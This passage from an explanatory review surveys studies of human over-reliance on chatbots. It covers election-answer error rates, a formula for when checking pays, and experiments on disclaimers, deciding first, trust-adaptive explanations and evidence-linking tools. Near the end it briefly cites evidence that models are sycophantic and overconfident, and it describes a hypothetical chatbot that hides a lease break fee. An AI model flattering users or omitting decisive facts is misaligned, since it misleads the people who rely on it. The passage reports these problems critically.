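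Liu and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour could be good time management under a 15-minute limit. Copying a correct paragraph looks the same as copying an incorrect one, so the recordings can show that someone isn't checking, but not whether checking would have been worthwhile. That depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how serious its errors are.

### How often chatbots are wrong about voting

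Several organisations tested chatbots on election questions before the American midterms of November 2026, without planting errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports tests of seven AI products using common Google searches. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote stated something inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in ten of ChatGPT's answers was inaccurate or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in three of Claude's.

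States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 6.9 per cent of Google's AI responses and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in 402 responses from both in January and February 2026. Part of the improvement may be because Google had begun to answer many of these questions with only a list of links, which contains few claims that could be wrong. Accurate answers could also be incomplete. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor.

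Forum AI got much less favourable results when it tested four chatbots on elections. Nearly 36 per cent of their answers contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The rates range from zero to 36 per cent because the tests used different questions and standards. Forum AI counts an answer with one wrong detail as a failure, even if the detail would not affect anyone's vote. Even the highest rate is well below the 64 per cent error rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants would have been no better off with AI.

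Comparing chatbots with guessing makes them look too good, however, because in a couple of minutes voters can look up the deadlines that state election offices publish. For other questions, the alternative is worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the fair comparison is with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either.

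### Rare errors

Defenders of the experiments can reply that rare errors are harder to catch. *AI Mismatches* (2025) suggests that users prepare for mistakes only when they expect them to be frequent. Rare errors may also be better hidden. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that, according to Forum AI, the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

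Less vigilance reduces the benefit of a better assistant but need not cancel it, because a user can't accept more errors than the assistant makes. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and a user accepts eight of them. If a better assistant gives only two wrong answers in 100 and the user, no longer checking, accepts both, the number of accepted errors still falls from eight to two.

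The harm each error could do is a better reason for concern. Someone who has stopped checking answers may also have started asking more important questions. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a health worker who accepts a wrong answer and may then give a patient the wrong dose, whereas being too cautious is usually safe. Two such errors could do more harm than eight mistakes about films. *AI Mismatches* similarly classifies using ChatGPT to draft legal motions as high-risk, because invented citations are hard to detect and their consequences are hard to undo.

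### When checking pays

Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error in time to correct it, L the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if:

e × d × L > c

In the following examples, an hour of the tenant's time is worth 24, and the other figures are also illustrative.

| Question | e | d | L | e × d × L | c |
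|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this film come out? | 5% | 100% | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| When is the deadline to register to vote? | 6% | 100% | 50 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| Is leaving the lease early free? | 10% | 90% | 690 | 62 | 4 |
| Will rents nearby fall next year? | 40% | 5% | 1,200 | 24 | 48 |

The loss of 690 is the break fee of 2,300 multiplied by a 30 per cent chance of moving. Reading the lease for ten minutes is worthwhile unless the chance of an error is below about 0.6 per cent, so even a very accurate chatbot's answer would be worth checking.

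The answer about future rents is the most likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth checking, because two hours of reading forecasts would seldom show whether it is right. That doesn't make the answer worth accepting. The tenant does better to say "I don't know" and choose a lease that would be tolerable whether rents rise or fall.

The formula leaves out false alarms. A hasty check can lead someone to give up a right answer, and the expected loss from this counts against checking.

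People rarely know e for a particular answer, and suspicion is a poor guide to it. Yazan and colleagues found that people were no more likely to check a chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. Deciding by the stakes and the chatbot's record on that kind of question is therefore safer. Early checks are worth more than the formula implies, because the tenant also learns from them how far to trust later answers on the same subject.

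Accepting an answer without checking can also leave people less skilled, even when the answer is right. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators, which take over a narrow step and leave the student to reason about the problem. Shaw and Nave cite a study suggesting that doctors who regularly used AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. A tenant who chooses a lease every few years may not mind losing practice at comparing rents, but a student assigned the same comparison as homework learns little from a chatbot's correct answer.

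## Designs and rules meant to make trust match accuracy

Users can check answers themselves, but designers can also change what users see and when they see it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides these changes into those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The changes also differ in their effects. Some only make people accept fewer answers, right or wrong, while others improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

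User C, in the earlier example, accepted 72 of an assistant's 80 right answers and 6 of its 20 wrong ones. If a stern warning made C reject a random third of the answers C had accepted, both right and wrong, C would still accept 48 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Over-reliance would fall from 30 to 20 per cent, which a researcher could report as a success. But under-reliance would rise from 10 to 40 per cent, and C's correct judgements would fall from 86 to 64.

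The earlier measure of discrimination can also be written as:

Discrimination = 1 − (over-reliance + under-reliance)

The warning lowers C's discrimination from 60 points to 40. General caution can still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with drug doses. For most purposes, though, a remedy has to reduce the sum of these two error rates, and a study that reports only over-reliance can't show whether it did.

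### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested methods such as delaying the AI's suggestion, letting people choose whether to see it, and making them submit their own decision first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2021 experiment, deciding first reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did, and also lowered the trust they reported.

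Later results are mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022), also described in the 2026 paper, found that veterinary radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it. That is an improvement only if the extra disagreements were mainly with the AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373), in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The methods were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

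Spillner and colleagues tested the effect of having people make their own prediction before seeing an AI's. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the records of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four of them. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest saw it only after making their own. Some participants in each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

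Deciding first increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). Someone who would otherwise have accepted 40 per cent of the wrong predictions would accept about 51 per cent. Overall agreement with the predictions rose much less (coefficient 0.18, p = 0.06). The extra agreement therefore seems to have been mostly with wrong predictions, which would mean that people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

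Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. A first decision may also stop protecting against over-reliance when the AI argues against it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI responded to people's first choices by explaining why its own choice was better, and over-reliance was about as high as with ordinary one-sided explanations. A tenant who tells a chatbot "I'd take the one-year lease" also gives it a specific position to argue against. But such arguments can't account for the student experiment, where over-reliance rose even when the AI gave no explanation.

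The two experiments on deciding first conflict less than they seem to. The 2021 comparison group saw an explanation along with the AI's answer, and explanations can themselves increase over-reliance, so deciding first may have looked better than it would have against the answer alone. The 2026 result also has weaknesses, because it rests on four wrong predictions and participants were paid a flat £3 however well they did. Together, the experiments suggest that deciding first helps in some tasks and backfires in others. Participants who decided first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8, or about ten seconds more per student.

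### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to a chatbot's advice. They asked 400 people in the United States to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time.

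One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. For a second group, the researchers added a fixed reminder to verify the information. For a third, they highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The last group got the argument without the answer, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows the LSAT results for cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column follows from the other two.

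| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 14 |
| Without the answer | 58% | 63% | 21 |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, but also seem to have made them follow less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. Of the three changes, only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, raising it from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

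The evidence that the disclaimer helps is weak. It produced the only significant improvement among 12 tests of the ratio, and the improvement did not recur with the jars. The wording was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it could help only by prompting people to examine the advice. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a permanent warning, as hospital staff do with alarms that go off too often.

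However, discrimination was higher with all three changes than without them. Each group made fewer than 200 relevant LSAT decisions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment is stronger evidence that these changes reliably reduce over-reliance than that they never improve discrimination.

The jar task is a clearer example of a change in overall acceptance. The researchers left out the last step of the calculation. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share of good advice that people followed fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share of bad advice they rejected rose from 15 to 43 per cent. The gap between how often they followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice barely changed, from 6 points to 10. Many participants apparently ignored the advice because finishing the calculation was too much trouble.

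All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. People took longer to deal with advice that used highlighting or left out the answer. For the jars, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time spent on their first estimate. A company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction would have little reason to adopt any of these designs.

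### Telling users about a model's limits

A more specific warning might tell people where a system tends to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom and an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Participants received one of five introductions to the AI. The most detailed included examples of confident and unconfident predictions, and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result even though the skin was the same.

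Each person then looked at 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

The warning about limits changed these case-by-case ratings compared with the introduction without examples, and on some measures it brought them closer to the AI's actual performance. It had no reliable effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers controlled for differences between participants, such as how readily they already trusted AI. Examples without the warning made little difference, whether they showed the AI at its best or worst.

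Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. They divided the cases into five sets, and the set a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, compared with about 3 per cent for the introduction.

Much of that difference may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 out of 100, people who saw a set on which the AI was right 70 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and people who saw a set on which it was right half the time would be 20 points off, even though nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. The set of cases explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4 per cent.

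Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they judged the predictions without knowing the true diagnoses. The researchers measured ratings rather than decisions, so the study can't show whether disclosing limits would stop anyone from accepting a wrong result. A narrow statement, such as that the chatbot hasn't read the lease, might help a tenant more because the tenant would know exactly what to check.

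### Adapting to how much the user trusts the AI

All the remedies so far treat every user alike, including those who already trust the AI too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead adapted the AI's behaviour to each user's current level of trust.

People with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options and were right 67 per cent of the time on their own. Medical doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients and were right 74 per cent of the time on their own. There were 30 people in each group for the science questions and 20 in each for the diagnoses.

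Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One version of the AI stated its confidence accurately and was right 71 per cent of the time. Another, which the researchers used only for the science questions, was overconfident and right 64 per cent of the time.

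Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer when a person's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when it was 9 or 10. Those reasons resemble the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

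| Change compared with no adaptation | Low trust, supporting explanation | High trust, reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate the explanation targets | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The ranges cover the three combinations of task and AI. The paper's summary reports "up to 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance and 20% improvement in decision accuracy", which are the largest figures in the last two rows. The 38% comes from moments of low trust and the 20% from moments of high trust. Both count only problems on which the person and the AI first disagreed, so neither describes the improvement over a whole session. The figures appear to be percentage points, and the 38 is a fall in the sum of two rates, which could reach 200 per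 cent.

Even so, discrimination rises by exactly as much as this sum falls, so the remedy did more than make people cautious. The result also held with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. When trust was very low or very high, adaptation reduced the sum from 83.5 to 68.2 per cent, so discrimination rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. Final accuracy in those cases rose from 58.4 to 67.8 per cent.

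Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

These are the most encouraging results of any remedy here, but the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, then compared only the moments when trust was low or high. An explanation can change a person's later trust, so the groups may have had different kinds of people at those moments. The samples were also small. When the researchers averaged over people instead of problems, most comparisons of error rates had fewer than ten people left.

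The remedy also depends on information that a chatbot seldom has. Participants rated their trust after every problem, just after learning the right answer. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead inferred trust from each session's history, their best method's estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51), and the method was poor at detecting very low or very high trust.

High trust is sometimes justified. It was excessive in the experiment because the AI was wrong about a third of the time. But if a tenant highly trusts a chatbot that is nearly always right about arithmetic, giving the tenant reasons for doubt would mostly cast doubt on correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing the user's trust with the system's actual reliability.

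*Who Should I Trust* (2023) comes closer to that by estimating, for each decision, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. The study tested three ways of using the estimates, including displaying them and adapting the AI's recommendation. Together they reduced over-trust without causing under-trust and improved decisions. Such estimates would be hard for a chatbot to make about a lease, since it has no record of how well the tenant chooses leases.

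### Tying each claim to its evidence

Another approach is to make answers easier to check. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources reduced agreement with wrong answers. However, a source may be a long document, and a link doesn't show which sentence in it supports which claim.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Users can see which claims in the answer have support, which have none, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. Ordinary fact-checking misses these omissions. A similar tool could compare the lease with the chatbot's advice and list the break fee as an omission.

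Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two texts about missions to Mars that a language model had drafted from four papers. They used PaperTrail for one text and an interface with ordinary source links for the other.

| Average result | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 73% | 75% |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
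| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust and usability, but the differences in editing and confidence could easily be due to chance. People grew more sceptical of the model but left about as much of its text in place. Many blamed the limit of about 20 minutes per task, and some complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen. One said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

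The study can't show whether PaperTrail improves discrimination. It measures reliance by counting how many words people changed, so correcting one false figure would barely affect the score, while rewriting a sound paragraph would count as appropriate independence. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly.

Displaying evidence can make people less careful. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked work by AI agents and often accepted wrong results because the steps looked sensible or simply because evidence was shown. They recognised wrong results 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65 per cent with a display focused on the outcome. The tasks were not evenly spread across the displays, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits Fok and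 Weld's argument about verification.

Splitting a task into smaller parts can make it easier to verify, but someone still has to judge the parts. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) split fact-checking into steps that users could check one by one, and concluded that good judgement at those steps was critical to the method's success.

Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose directing people to the steps that most need checking. Their rule multiplies a step's uncertainty by how much depends on it. Users could also change an assumption and have the model continue from there. For example, a tenant could delete the assumption that they will stay for two years and see whether the recommendation changes. Much of this, including the editing feature, is still a proposal, and Conklin and North have not yet reported results from tests with users.

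### Rules for the model's own conduct

Developers can also try to make the replies more trustworthy. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, including "honesty and transparency" and "human agency". Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude, a long explanation of the character and values it wants the model to have, in January 2026.

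OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, within limits that the company sets, and lists honesty as a separate value. Anthropic makes honesty close to an absolute rule. It wants Claude to avoid even white lies and true but selective statements that create false impressions, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". In the lease example, both approaches give the chatbot a reason to mention the break fee. OpenAI's does so because the tenant presumably wants a lease that suits them, and Anthropic's because praising the lower rent while hiding the fee would mislead the tenant.

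Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how sure it is, and OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec told models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The October revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style because OpenAI thinks more capable models need to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Either company's policy could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as accurate wording about certainty did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. But a model can follow such a policy only as well as it can recognise its own errors.

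OpenAI's value of human agency concerns people's ability to direct their own lives and decisions. Anthropic discusses reliance more directly. It accepts that people can reasonably depend on a source they can't check, such as an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to whether it is. This is close to the idea of warranted trust, and it doesn't require users to verify every claim.

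Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. Conlon and Schwardmann's findings on sycophancy and Moore's on overconfidence give reason to doubt that models fully comply, but neither study tested compliance with a particular company's rules. A direct test would give a model questions with known answers and compare how certain it sounded with how often it was right. It would also ask for advice in cases where one unwelcome fact should change the decision, and count how often the model mentioned that fact unprompted.
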